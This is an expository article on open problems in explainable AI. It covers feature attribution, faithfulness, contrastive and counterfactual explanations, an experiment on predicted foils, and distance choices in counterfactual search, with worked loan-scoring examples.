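# Open problems in contrastive, counterfactual and uncertainty-communicating explainable AI

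## What it means to explain one output of a model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to tell people why an AI system gave a particular output. For example, when a lender's software turns down an application, the applicant wants to know why. An explanation method is any procedure that produces an account of the reason. Researchers have proposed many methods, but they have not settled how to explain why a system gave one output rather than another, how to say what would have changed the output, how to convey uncertainty, how to explain when time is short, or how to do any of this in ordinary language. It is also unclear how far a second team can reproduce an explanation or a published finding about explanations.

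Explainable AI exists because many AI systems are black boxes, which observers can study only through their inputs and outputs. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) take two causes of this from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. A company may keep the workings secret from everyone but its own engineers, or the system may be too complex for any human to follow. Sokol and Flach add that opacity comes in degrees and depends on who is looking. Someone who knows only that flipping a switch lights the bulb can use it, while someone who knows that closing the circuit lets a current heat the filament can also apply that knowledge to other circuits. They therefore define explainability as something that produces understanding in a particular audience, so the same printout can explain a decision to a data scientist but not to the customer.

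### A classifier and its decision boundary

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "approve" and "refuse". Many classifiers do this by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Take a lender that approves a loan if the score z is at least 0, where

z = 0.05 × income − 0.8 × missed payments − 0.04 × debt − 1.0

and both income and debt are in thousands. Income, missed payments and debt are the model's features, and the numbers multiplying them are its weights. An applicant with an income of 40, one missed payment and a debt of 20 gets z = 2.0 − 0.8 − 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.6. The lender refuses.

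The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output switches from one category to the other. For this lender, it is a flat surface. Among applicants with exactly one missed payment, it is the straight line income = 36 + 0.8 × debt. The lender approves applicants on or above the line and refuses those below it. The boundary of a neural network, or of a model that combines hundreds of decision trees, can bend many times.

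A global explanation describes how a model behaves for every input, while a local explanation gives the reason for one output, such as why the loan model put this applicant on this side of the boundary. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2024) use these terms in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* and note that the distinction is one of the few that people in the field agree on. The loan model's formula is a short global explanation that anyone can read. Complex models have nothing as readable, and most of the work on them has gone into local explanations.

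A local explanation can be right about one case and wrong about the model in general. Suppose a different lender's model counted debt only for people earning under 60. Debt would matter a good deal across all applicants, but it would have no effect on the result for someone earning 90. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes this point and requires an explanation to match the model's behaviour at least near the case being explained.

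### Feature attribution

The most familiar kind of local explanation is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the output. In the loan example, the terms of the score give shares measured from zero: income adds 2.0, the missed payment and the debt each subtract 0.8, and the constant subtracts 1.0. This baseline compares the applicant with a person who has no income and no debt. The average applicant would be an equally reasonable baseline. If the average applicant has an income of 50, half a missed payment and a debt of 25, the average score is 0.1.

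| | This applicant | Share measured from zero | Average applicant | Share measured from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −1.0 | | +0.1 |
| Income | 40 | +2.0 | 50 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Debt | 20 | −0.8 | 25 | +0.2 |
| Score z | | −0.6 | | −0.6 |

Both columns are calculated correctly and add up to the same score. Yet income is the applicant's only strength in the first column and the main reason for refusal in the second, while debt changes from a burden to a small advantage. An attribution always depends on a baseline, so a reader who does not know the baseline cannot interpret the numbers.

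LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, is one of the two dominant methods. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. LIME balances how closely the formula matches the model near the original input against how simple the formula is. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and LIME shows a doctor that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it. If the model's decision boundary bends sharply even close to the original input, no linear formula will fit well. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the misfit can still be measured and shown to the user.

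*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). SHAP starts from the model's average output, adds the applicant's features one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. If a model penalised missed payments only for people deep in debt, the size of each change would depend on which of the two features came first, so SHAP averages over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee proved that it is the only additive attribution that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the output, an absent feature gets no share, and a feature whose effect is at least as large in a second model does not get a smaller share there.

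The theorem is sometimes taken to make SHAP the correct attribution. It does so only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent, and that decision is the choice of baseline again. For a linear model with independent features, each SHAP share is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average, which gives the right-hand column of the table. (The formula printed in the paper puts the starting value at the model's constant, −1.0 for the lender. The shares add up only if one starts from the average output, as the paper does elsewhere.)

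### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computes, and convincing if people find it believable. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that many researchers run the two together, or never name the one they are measuring. (Their own word for convincing is "plausible", which writers on counterfactual explanations use for something else, resemblance to real cases.)

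If the lender told the refused applicant that the decision reflected an unstable job history, many people would find the explanation convincing. But it would be unfaithful, because the model has no input for job history, and a different history would leave z at −0.6. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more serious example, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. If the explanation is believable but false, the judge relies on reasoning that the model never used, and they suggest that this may be the worst outcome.

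Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test its faithfulness, because people who need the explanation do not already know how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even an improvement in users' decisions does not prove that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had no bearing on the output.

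What is left is to compare the explanation with the model's own behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the tests that researchers use for this:

- Two models that always give the same outputs reason in the same way, so a method should explain them alike.
- Similar inputs with similar outputs call for similar explanations.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently, so deleting the parts marked as important should change the output.

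All three assumptions are open to doubt. A lender could replace its formula with an enormous lookup table and make identical decisions without doing the same calculation. The third assumption fails whenever features interact, as debt and missed payments did above. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the assumptions. They also expect that critics will always find some input on which a given method fails, because an explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn". They would rather measure how faithful a method is, to show that it is faithful enough for a certain model, task or range of inputs. That seems a more useful standard, though their paper leaves the measures for others to work out.

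### Who asks for an explanation

At least four parties might want an explanation of the refused loan, including the applicant, who wants the reason and probably also wants to know what to do next or whether to object. The question is often why the loan was refused (the fact) rather than approved (the foil), and an attribution table does not answer it directly. The table also does not show what would have to change for the outcome to be different. Finding that out requires searching for a similar input with a different outcome.

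The loan officer and the doctor in the flu example both make decisions with a model's help, and each needs to know whether to accept a particular output. An explanation helps such a person if it shows them something they can check against their own knowledge, and it does harm if they accept a wrong output because of it.

Developers use explanations to look for faults, so an explanation succeeds for them when it exposes one. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

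A regulator is usually concerned with many decisions at once, and one applicant's shares cannot show whether a model treats some group unfairly. The law may also require the lender to explain its decisions. Longo and colleagues cite the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires banks to give reasons for turning someone down, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. *Managing explanations* (2025), by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, defines explainability for financial supervisors as the extent to which a model's output "can be explained to a human", without specifying which human.

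These needs can conflict. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes how the formality that regulators and auditors expect may conflict with the simplicity that users want, managers' wish to build trust and developers' wish for efficiency. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) reports interviews with organisations that used these methods. Engineers and data scientists were the main consumers of local explanations, which they used to check models before release, and few explanations reached the people affected. Showing that a method helps engineers is therefore only weak evidence that it would help the applicant.

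### What the surveys listed as open

Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers, most of them surveys, and collected every challenge raised in them. The most common by far, found in 23 papers, was the need for more formalism, meaning agreed definitions and measures. The questions about contrast, language, uncertainty, time and reproducibility were also on the list, but they appeared in hardly any of the papers.

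| Open question | Papers raising it | What Saeed and Omlin reported |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive and counterfactual explanations | 2 | No standard way to evaluate new methods |
| Natural language | 1 | Vague words are easier to follow but easy to misread |
| Uncertainty | 2 | Methods such as SHAP give shares without saying how uncertain the shares are |
| Time | 2 | A plant operator must grasp an explanation quickly, while a scientist can study it at length |
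| Reproducibility | 1 | Researchers should share data and code, and journals should require it |

The counts show what survey authors chose to write about before February 2021. They are weak evidence of how hard or important a question is, and some of these topics have grown a lot since then.

Two years later, in a preprint of October 2023, Longo and colleagues listed 27 open problems in nine categories. (The journal version of February 2024 adds a 28th, on models that several parties train together.) Unlike Saeed and Omlin, they brought together specialists from philosophy, psychology and computer science and asked what the field should do next. Their list covers topics that Saeed and Omlin's barely mentions or omits, including explanations for large language models and the abuse of explanations by malicious people. Counterfactual explanations appear under causality. Uncertainty, time and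 reproducibility have no entries of their own, though the preprint mentions poor reproducibility as a weakness of studies with human participants and slow computation as a weakness of attribution methods. These problems were still unsolved, so the lack of separate entries probably reflects how the specialists divided up the field.

The longest-running complaint is about definitions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) identifies 13 critical issues in the field, including two conceptual confusions and five false assumptions, and calls for a change of direction. *Position* (2026) argues that foundations should come before ad hoc methods and examines why earlier appeals of this sort have not led to cumulative progress. One reason it gives is that when an evaluation fails, it is often because the researchers never properly specified their goal.

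## Contrastive explanation, or why this outcome and not another

A contrastive explanation answers "why this outcome rather than that one?" When an applicant asks why a lender refused them a loan, the refusal is the fact, and the foil is the alternative they have in mind. The foil could be the loan they applied for, a smaller loan, or the decision their neighbour received, and the right answer may be different for each. Explainable AI has few agreed definitions, but contrastive explanation has several, because philosophers had worked on "why" questions for decades before computer scientists took them up.

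### The contrast inside a "why" question

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Judging an explanation therefore requires knowing which question it answers, and the question's wording often leaves that unclear. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, discusses van Fraassen's example "Why did Adam eat the apple?". The speaker may want to know why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why Adam rather than Satan ate it. "Because he was hungry" explains why Adam didn't throw the apple away, but not why he chose it over other fruit.

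In van Fraassen's account, a why-question has three parts. The topic is the fact that needs explaining. The contrast class is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind, including the fact itself. The relevance relation determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen had no adequate way to restrict this relation, so his account would accept some very strange explanations. This objection matters less for a classifier, because a faithful explanation can cite only what the model computes. The contrast class is a bigger problem, because a model has a fixed list of possible outputs, while the questioner may care about only one of them or about something that is not on the list.

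Some questions also rest on a mistake. In van Fraassen's terms, a question presupposes whatever every direct answer to it implies, and a reply that denies a presupposition is a correction. "Why did the lender refuse me rather than my neighbour?" presupposes that the neighbour got a loan. If the lender refused both, the applicant needs a correction, and a list of differences between the two files would mislead. Software that computes an answer for any foil a user types in would have to recognise such cases.

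### The Difference Condition

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton asks which causes can answer a contrastive question. One of his test cases is the question of why one man, Smith, rather than another, Jones, developed paresis, a brain disease that can follow untreated syphilis.

Explaining Smith's illness does not explain why he fell ill rather than Jones, because his illness did not prevent Jones from falling ill too. David Lewis, another philosopher, proposed citing a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil if the foil had occurred. Lipton shows that this requirement is too weak. Suppose that both men had syphilis. Smith's infection caused his paresis and would not have caused Jones's, so it meets Lewis's requirement, but it does not explain why only Smith fell ill.

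Lipton's own proposal, the Difference Condition, is that an explanation must cite something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If only Smith had syphilis, the syphilis explains the contrast. If both men had it, the explanation must be something else, perhaps a treatment that only Jones received. The idea resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator finds a cause by comparing two cases that differ in only one relevant respect.

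A contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one. Most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so Smith's infection does not show that he was bound to fall ill, but it does distinguish him from Jones, who was not infected. In another example, which Gijsbers takes from Lipton's later work, a preference for contemporary plays explains why Lipton went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. Gijsbers argues that the words "rather than *Candide*" let the speaker assume that Lipton saw one of the two plays. He uses this to argue against philosophers who hold that "why P rather than Q?" is merely "why P?" and "why not Q?" joined together.

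Contrastive explanations are attractive for complex AI models because they can leave out whatever the fact and the foil have in common. Lipton gives the practical example of a car belching black smoke. A complete list of the causes would include many that the car also needs to run normally, and removing one of those might simply stop the engine. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to lead to the fault.

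Lipton admits that the Difference Condition is too simple. Fact and foil usually differ in more than one way, and the differences can work against each other, as a good income and a large debt do. The condition is also easy to apply only when both cases are real, as Smith's and Jones's are. An applicant who asks "why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" is comparing a real decision with one that never happened. Lipton suggests that a comparison with another person often stands in for this kind of question. We ask about Jones because we want to know what would have been different about Smith if Smith had stayed well. That question is too vague on its own, since there are many ways to stay well. Mentioning Jones makes it more definite by holding fixed everything in Smith's past that matches Jones's.

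Gijsbers reads the example differently. He thinks "why Smith rather than Jones?" is two questions, why Smith fell ill instead of staying well and why Jones stayed well instead of falling ill, and that one generalisation about syphilis answers both. He calls this a contrast of parallels and says it is a mistake to treat Jones's illness as a foil for Smith's. The distinction is useful for the lender because "Why was I refused rather than approved?" concerns two possible outputs for one file, whereas a complete answer to "Why was I refused when my neighbour was approved?" must also say something about the neighbour's file.

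### A formal definition and its faults

Tim Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) turned Lipton's condition into a formal definition for use in AI. Much as Gijsbers does, Miller distinguishes "counterfactual" questions ("why P rather than Q?"), where Q is hypothetical, from "bi-factual" questions ("why P but Q?"), where Q happened in another situation.

The definition rests on structural causal models, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used to define causes and explanations. Such a model consists of variables and equations that fix the value of each variable from the values of others. To intervene on a variable is to replace its equation with a chosen value. Roughly, a variable's value is a cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would have been absent had the variable taken another value, perhaps with certain other variables held where they actually were. (A cause may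 also consist of several values together, provided that none is superfluous.)

McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, restate Miller's account of "rather than" questions. A contrastive cause is a pair of settings, x and x′, for the same variables, and it has to meet five conditions:

- x is at least part of a cause of the fact.
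- The foil did not occur.
- Under some intervention, x′ would be at least part of a cause of the foil.
- x and x′ differ on every variable they mention, which is Lipton's Difference Condition.
- Nothing more could go into the pair without breaking one of the other conditions.

Suppose an image classifier labels an animal a spider only if eight legs are visible. One leg is hidden in a photograph, and the classifier outputs "unknown". The contrastive cause of "unknown" rather than "spider" is the pair (seven visible legs, eight visible legs). The number of eyes is not part of the cause because it would be the same in both cases.

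A contrastive explanation is a contrastive cause that the listener does not already know. Miller represents the listener's knowledge as the set of situations they consider possible. The fact must hold and the foil must fail in all of these situations, while the cited cause must hold in some but not others. This definition suits someone who understands how forest fires start and wants to know what started this one. The loan applicant, by contrast, knows their own income, debts and payment record but not the lender's formula. McAreavey and Liu's form of the definition treats the causal model as settled, so citing the applicant's own debt, which they already know about, would not count as an explanation.

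McAreavey and Liu object instead that Miller built on an early definition of explanation by Halpern and Pearl that gives odd results. In one of their examples, lightning is enough to start a forest fire, while a dropped match starts one only if someone has also spilled benzine. The listener knows that lightning struck, and that if anyone dropped a match, there was benzine too. Under Miller's definition, one explanation of why there was a fire rather than no fire is that nobody dropped a match rather than someone dropping one. McAreavey and Liu call this "seemingly nonsensical". The early definition can also fail to give any explanation when an obvious one exists. If either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire, and the listener is not yet certain that there was one, neither counts as an explanation.

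They propose two amended versions, one based on Halpern's later definition of explanation and the other on a definition by Borner. Both remove the undropped match. The version based on Halpern's definition allows the lightning and a dropped match as explanations. Borner's distinguishes actual explanations, such as the lightning, from potential ones, here the match and the benzine. Neither is perfectly clean, since both still allow the fire itself, rather than no fire, to explain why there was a fire. (Halpern's conditions at least mark that answer as trivial.)

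McAreavey and Liu also give a more general recipe. It starts with any definition of ordinary explanation, uses it to explain the fact and then the foil under some intervention, and keeps as many as possible of the variables on which the two explanations differ. They proved that Miller's definition and both amendments are equivalent to this recipe as long as the fact and the foil cannot both be true. Adding a contrast therefore doesn't fix a poor definition of explanation. If the definition admits irrelevant causes, the contrastive version does too, and the example of the undropped match suggests that the contrast can make them look even stranger.

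### Three outcomes instead of two

So far the lender has had only two options. Suppose that it can also offer a smaller loan. Each outcome now has a score, and the highest score wins:

- Full loan: 0.05 × income − 0.8 × missed payments − 0.04 × debt − 1.0
- Smaller loan: 0.02 × income − 0.8 × missed payments − 0.01 × debt − 0.1
- Refusal: 0

The applicant still has an income of 40, one missed payment and a debt of 20. The table shows the scores for this application and for two altered versions of it.

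| | As submitted | Debt cleared | No missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loan | −0.6 | **+0.2** | +0.2 |
| Smaller loan | −0.3 | −0.1 | **+0.5** |
| Refusal | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome | Refusal | Full loan | Smaller loan |

The answer to "Why not the full loan?" is the debt, since without it the lender would have approved the full amount. For "Why not the smaller loan?", the answer is the missed payment rather than the debt, because the smaller loan would still score lower than refusal if the debt were cleared.

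Each altered application is also a counterfactual explanation, meaning a changed input, usually as close as possible to the original, for which the model gives a different output. Both are valid because both end the refusal, and a search that accepts any output other than refusal may return either one. A counterfactual explanation therefore answers a contrastive question only if the search is restricted to the right foil. Otherwise, an applicant who wanted the full loan could learn that the missed payment was the obstacle, which explains the refusal, even though a clean record would have brought them only the smaller loan.

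Comparing two scores at a time is not enough either. Without the missed payment, the full loan would score 0.2, higher than refusal, so the missed payment helps to explain why refusal scored higher than the full loan. It does not explain why the applicant failed to get the full loan, because the smaller loan would have scored higher than both. Miller's definition does not distinguish these two cases. Its third condition allows an intervention on any of the variables, so one may also lower the debt to 6, where the missed payment determines whether the applicant gets the full loan or a refusal. Whether the missed payment helps to explain the outcome therefore depends on how much else one is willing to change.

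Suppose that another applicant has the same income and debt but no missed payments. The lender offers the smaller loan, and this applicant asks why it did not offer the full one. Subtracting the smaller loan's score from the full loan's gives 0.03 × income − 0.03 × debt − 0.9. Missed payments drop out because they count equally against both loans. The full loan scores higher only if income exceeds debt by more than 30, and here the difference is 20. This illustrates Lipton's condition that a factor bearing equally on the fact and the foil cannot explain the contrast between them, however much it affects each score.

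If a lender can only approve or refuse a loan, any change that ends the refusal brings approval, so there is only one possible foil. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, note that people often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations. They consider the two distinct when there are several classes but say that the distinction blurs when there are only two. The explanations still differ in form, since a contrastive explanation cites what separates two outcomes and a counterfactual one describes an altered input.

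### Whose foil to use

Most technical work has concentrated on computing the contrast once the foil is known, which leaves open how to choose the foil. The most common choice is the model's runner-up. Some methods based on decision trees, for example, use the nearest leaf that gives a different class. This requires little computation and no input from the user, but the user may have a different alternative in mind. The lender's runner-up is the smaller loan, at −0.3, so the explanation would concern the missed payment. The applicant asked for the full loan and probably wants to know why it wasn't approved.

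The user could state the foil. This is easy for the loan, because the application form already records which loan the applicant wanted. It is harder for professionals who use a model as an adviser, since their foil is the decision they would have made alone, and the system can obtain it only if they decide before seeing the advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people disliked getting AI support after they had decided.

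They therefore propose a third option, predicting the foil from how people usually reason about the task. They imagine a clinician who expects to prescribe medication B when the system recommends medication A. A conventional explanation lists the merits of A without addressing what was wrong with B. A contrastive one could cover both why B suits most patients, which is that the treatment is short, and why the system recommends A for this patient, which is that A is less likely to interact with the patient's other drugs. Where professional guidelines exist, their recommendation could serve as the foil. In an earlier study by Maia Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians said they would like explanations that compare the system's suggestion with the existing standard of care.

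The choice of foil matters more as the number of possible outputs grows. A language model assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of many thousands, and the second most likely next word is often a near-synonym of the first. An explanation of why the output was "refused" rather than "denied" could be faithful and still be useless to someone who wants to know about the decision. They need a different answer as the foil, and that answer might begin with the same words as the output.

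### An experiment with predicted foils

Buçinca and colleagues tested their proposal on a task that amateurs could attempt. Participants read about a fictional person and chose the best of seven exercises for them. In one example, Natalie is 62, does little physical activity, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The system has four modules:

- The task model recommends an exercise, which is the fact. For Natalie it is pilates.
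- The human model predicts what most people would choose, which is the foil. Here it is resistance training. The researchers trained this module on the unassisted choices of laypeople.
- The contrast module calculates how far the exercise's intensity, goals and setting count for or against each option, subtracts one set of numbers from the other, and keeps only the differences. It is the same operation as subtracting the scores of the two loans.
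- The presentation module uses the language model GPT-4 to turn the result into prose and add a little common knowledge. Natalie's explanation concedes that resistance training may build more muscle and adds that pilates does more for flexibility.

The researchers recruited 800 adults in the United States and kept 628 for the analysis. Each participant answered five questions without help, then fourteen under one of five conditions, then five more without help. One group had no AI help on the fourteen middle questions. Another saw the AI's recommendation with a one-sided explanation, which gave all the reasons for the AI's choice and mentioned no alternative. The other three groups saw contrastive explanations, in which the foil was predicted, chosen at random, or the participant's own initial answer.

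The learning score is the share of correct answers in the final block, adjusted for how well participants did in the first block. The significance tests account for multiple comparisons.

| Condition | Learning score | Against no AI | Against one-sided explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 0.47 | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p = 0.02) |
| Contrastive, participant's own foil | 0.43 | Higher (p = 0.006) | Not significant |
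| Contrastive, random foil | 0.41 | Higher (p = 0.02) | Not reported |
| One-sided explanation | 0.39 | Not significant | |
| No AI | 0.32 | | |

The main result is the gap between 0.47 and 0.39, which is about 0.35 of a standard deviation, or two-fifths of a question on a five-question test. The gain is modest, but it came from changing only the explanation. The one-sided explanations that most systems offer did not produce a significant improvement over having no AI.

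The evidence that the foil has to be a good one is weaker. The predicted foil beat the random one by 0.06, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that even a random exercise from their list was a fairly sensible option, and that a random foil would do worse in medicine, where most treatments would be absurd for a given patient. That is reasonable, but their experiment did not test the prediction about medicine. The results also fit the view that comparing two options helps people learn, almost regardless of what the second option is.

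The predicted foil also did not differ significantly from the participant's own, even though the participant's own foil is by definition the right one. This comparison is not quite clean, because the group with its own foils received a mixture of contrastive and one-sided explanations. When a participant's first answer agreed with the AI's, there was nothing to contrast, so the participant saw a one-sided explanation.

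The comparisons with the group that had no AI also call for some caution. The researchers removed participants who performed close to chance during the study, but they describe this filter as applying to the groups with AI. If they removed weak performers from those groups alone, the AI could look more helpful than it was, though the adjustment for earlier scores should reduce this effect. The comparison between contrastive and one-sided explanations does not have this problem.

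Learning did not reduce accuracy significantly while the AI was available. Participants were right 56% of the time with a predicted foil and 57% with their own foil, neither significantly different from the 58% with one-sided explanations. Without AI, they were right 31% of the time.

Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance, which means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong. The researchers simulated an AI that got four of its fourteen recommendations wrong. Participants followed the wrong recommendations 58% of the time whether they saw a predicted foil or a one-sided explanation, and the rates in the other two contrastive groups were similar. The study's design may be partly responsible, because each wrong recommendation was the answer laypeople were most likely to give and the foil was even worse, so the comparison steered people towards the mistake. Buçinca and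 colleagues do not know what would happen if the foil were better than the recommendation. They mention an earlier fact-checking study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it presented evidence both for and against a claim, possibly because they saw a proper case for the other side.

The simulation also limits what the experiment shows about faithfulness. The contrast module used weights fitted to the judgements of an expert in exercise science. The four wrong recommendations came from the model of laypeople, so their explanations gave an expert's reasons for choices that didn't come from expert reasoning. The experiment tests whether contrast helps people learn a subject, not whether it helps them understand a model.

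Across all the groups with AI, how competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. Those who saw a predicted foil felt more competent and more in control than those whose own answers the AI had criticised, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned. The benefit of predicted foils also varied between people. Among participants who saw them, those who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking reached 0.52 on the final test, against 0.42 for those who scored low.

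These results all come from one task, which crowdworkers did in a single session, with the final test right after the practice. Buçinca and colleagues say they do not know whether the gains would last or whether experts would learn the same way. They expect less benefit in work such as hiring, where each case offers fewer facts to learn. They also think their foils could be better. They used a single model to represent everyone's reasoning, although the laypeople whose answers trained it had often disagreed about which exercise to choose. A model of each person's reasoning might produce foils closer to the alternative that person has in mind, but they have not yet tested one.

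## Counterfactual explanation and the choice of the nearest alternative

Many altered versions of an application would produce the outcome the applicant says they wanted. A counterfactual explanation usually presents the version closest to the original, so someone has to decide what "closest" means.

A lender that can only approve or refuse applications requires a score of at least 0 for approval. An applicant with an income of 40, one missed payment and a debt of 20 scores −0.6. An income 12 higher, a debt 15 lower or no missed payments would each lead to approval, so all three are valid counterfactual explanations.

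### Searching for the closest input

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) defines a counterfactual as an input x′ that minimizes the distance d(x, x′) from the original input x, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x), where f is the model. If the question has a particular foil y′, the condition becomes f(x′) = y′.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, introduced counterfactual explanations to machine learning. They replaced the strict condition with a penalty, so that the search has a single quantity to minimise:

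λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term grows as the model's output for x′ gets further from the target y′, and the second term grows as x′ gets further from the original input. λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to the distance term. If λ is very small, leaving the input unchanged may minimize the sum. As λ grows, the penalty for missing the target dominates, and the solution approaches that of the constrained problem.

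This search keeps the neural network's weights fixed and adjusts the input, the reverse of training. At each step, the program calculates how a slight change in each feature would affect the total (the gradient) and moves the features in the direction that lowers the total. When the search settles, the program raises λ and continues until the output is close enough to the target. The search can settle on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

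In the lender example, suppose that f is the score, y′ is 0, λ is 10, and distance is the sum of the changes, with income and debt measured in units of 10 and missed payments in units of 1. The search starts from the application itself. At first, each unit of change reduces the penalty at a rate of 6.0 for income, 4.8 for debt and 9.6 for missed payments, but adds only 1 to the distance, so the search changes all three. These rates fall as the score rises. The rate for debt drops below 1 first, followed by the rate for income, and the search undoes both changes and relies on missed payments alone. It ends at a score of −0.0625. Raising λ to 100 brings the score to −0.00625, and the answer approaches a reduction of three-quarters of a missed payment.

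A search for the nearest counterfactual can return values that a feature cannot take, such as a quarter of a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with a race variable coded as 0 or 1, for which their search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. They fixed the variable at each permitted value in turn, searched over the other features, and kept the result closer to the original input.

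This remedy needs an adjustment for the lender, because the squared term also penalises a score that is too high. With no missed payments the score is 0.2, so the search would lower the applicant's income by 4 to bring the score back to 0. A model with a threshold needs a penalty that disappears once the score is high enough. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) uses such a penalty, called a hinge loss.

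### How the distance selects the explanation

With whole payments and a suitable penalty, the distances are as follows.

| Change | New score | Distance, debt in units of 10 | Distance, debt in units of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income +12 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Debt −15 | 0 | 1.5 | **0.75** |
| One missed payment fewer | 0.2 | **1.0** | 1.0 |

The model is the same in both columns, but the explanation changes from the missed payment to the debt. No fact about the model determines which unit is right.

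Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation and adding up the results. The median absolute deviation is the median distance between people's values and the middle value, so a given change counts for less in a feature that varies more. They offer this measure as a first choice to refine for each task. Using it makes the explanation depend on who else is in the data. Two lenders with identical formulas could explain the same refusal differently if debts varied twice as much among one lender's customers as among the other's.

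The nearest alternative also depends on how the changes are combined. The L1, or Manhattan, distance adds up their sizes, which tends to favour changing few features. Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, favours small changes to many features. With the original units, raising income by 7.3 and cutting debt by 5.9 has a Euclidean distance of 0.94, less than that of any of the three single changes. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) instead uses a cosine distance, which compares the proportions between the scaled features, so doubling every scaled value in an application would give a distance of zero.

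Wachter and colleagues show how much this can matter with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The table shows how one student's inputs would have had to differ for the network to predict an average grade instead of a below-average one.

| | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
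| Squared Euclidean distance, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared Euclidean distance, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| L1 distance, scaled by median absolute deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first answer requires an impossible grade average. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so a change of several points counts as small unless the features are put on a common scale.

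For both Black students in the published examples, all three measures gave a counterfactual that changed the student's race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual can leave race unchanged even when the prediction depends on it, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the features that affect the output.

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) express the distance-based methods they reviewed in a single definition and find that the methods differ only in their choice of distance function d.

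### Possible worlds and causal models

Wachter and colleagues call the ideal counterfactual a "closest possible world", an idea they take from David Lewis. For Lewis, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world where S holds. Freiesleben explains that in Lewis's account, close worlds share our laws of nature and avoid widespread violations of them, although particular facts may differ. Lewis admitted that the vague notion of similarity was the weak point of his theory.

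Counterfactual explanations inherit this weakness, although they reverse Lewis's procedure. Lewis starts with a change and asks what would follow, while the search starts with the approval and looks for a change that would produce it. The "worlds" in the search are also just lists of feature values, so anyone can calculate the distance between them.

Pearl instead defines counterfactuals through structural causal models, so setting one variable also changes the variables that depend on it. Wachter and colleagues consider their method closer to Pearl's in execution, since it also sets variables to new values, but it has no equations linking the features. Raising the applicant's income therefore leaves the debt at 20, even if in real life they would use the extra money to pay it off. The explanation shows what the model would output for a different application, not what would happen if the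 applicant earned more. Wachter and colleagues argue that this is still useful for finding mistakes in a person's records, since a mistake in one entry need not affect the others.

### Adversarial examples

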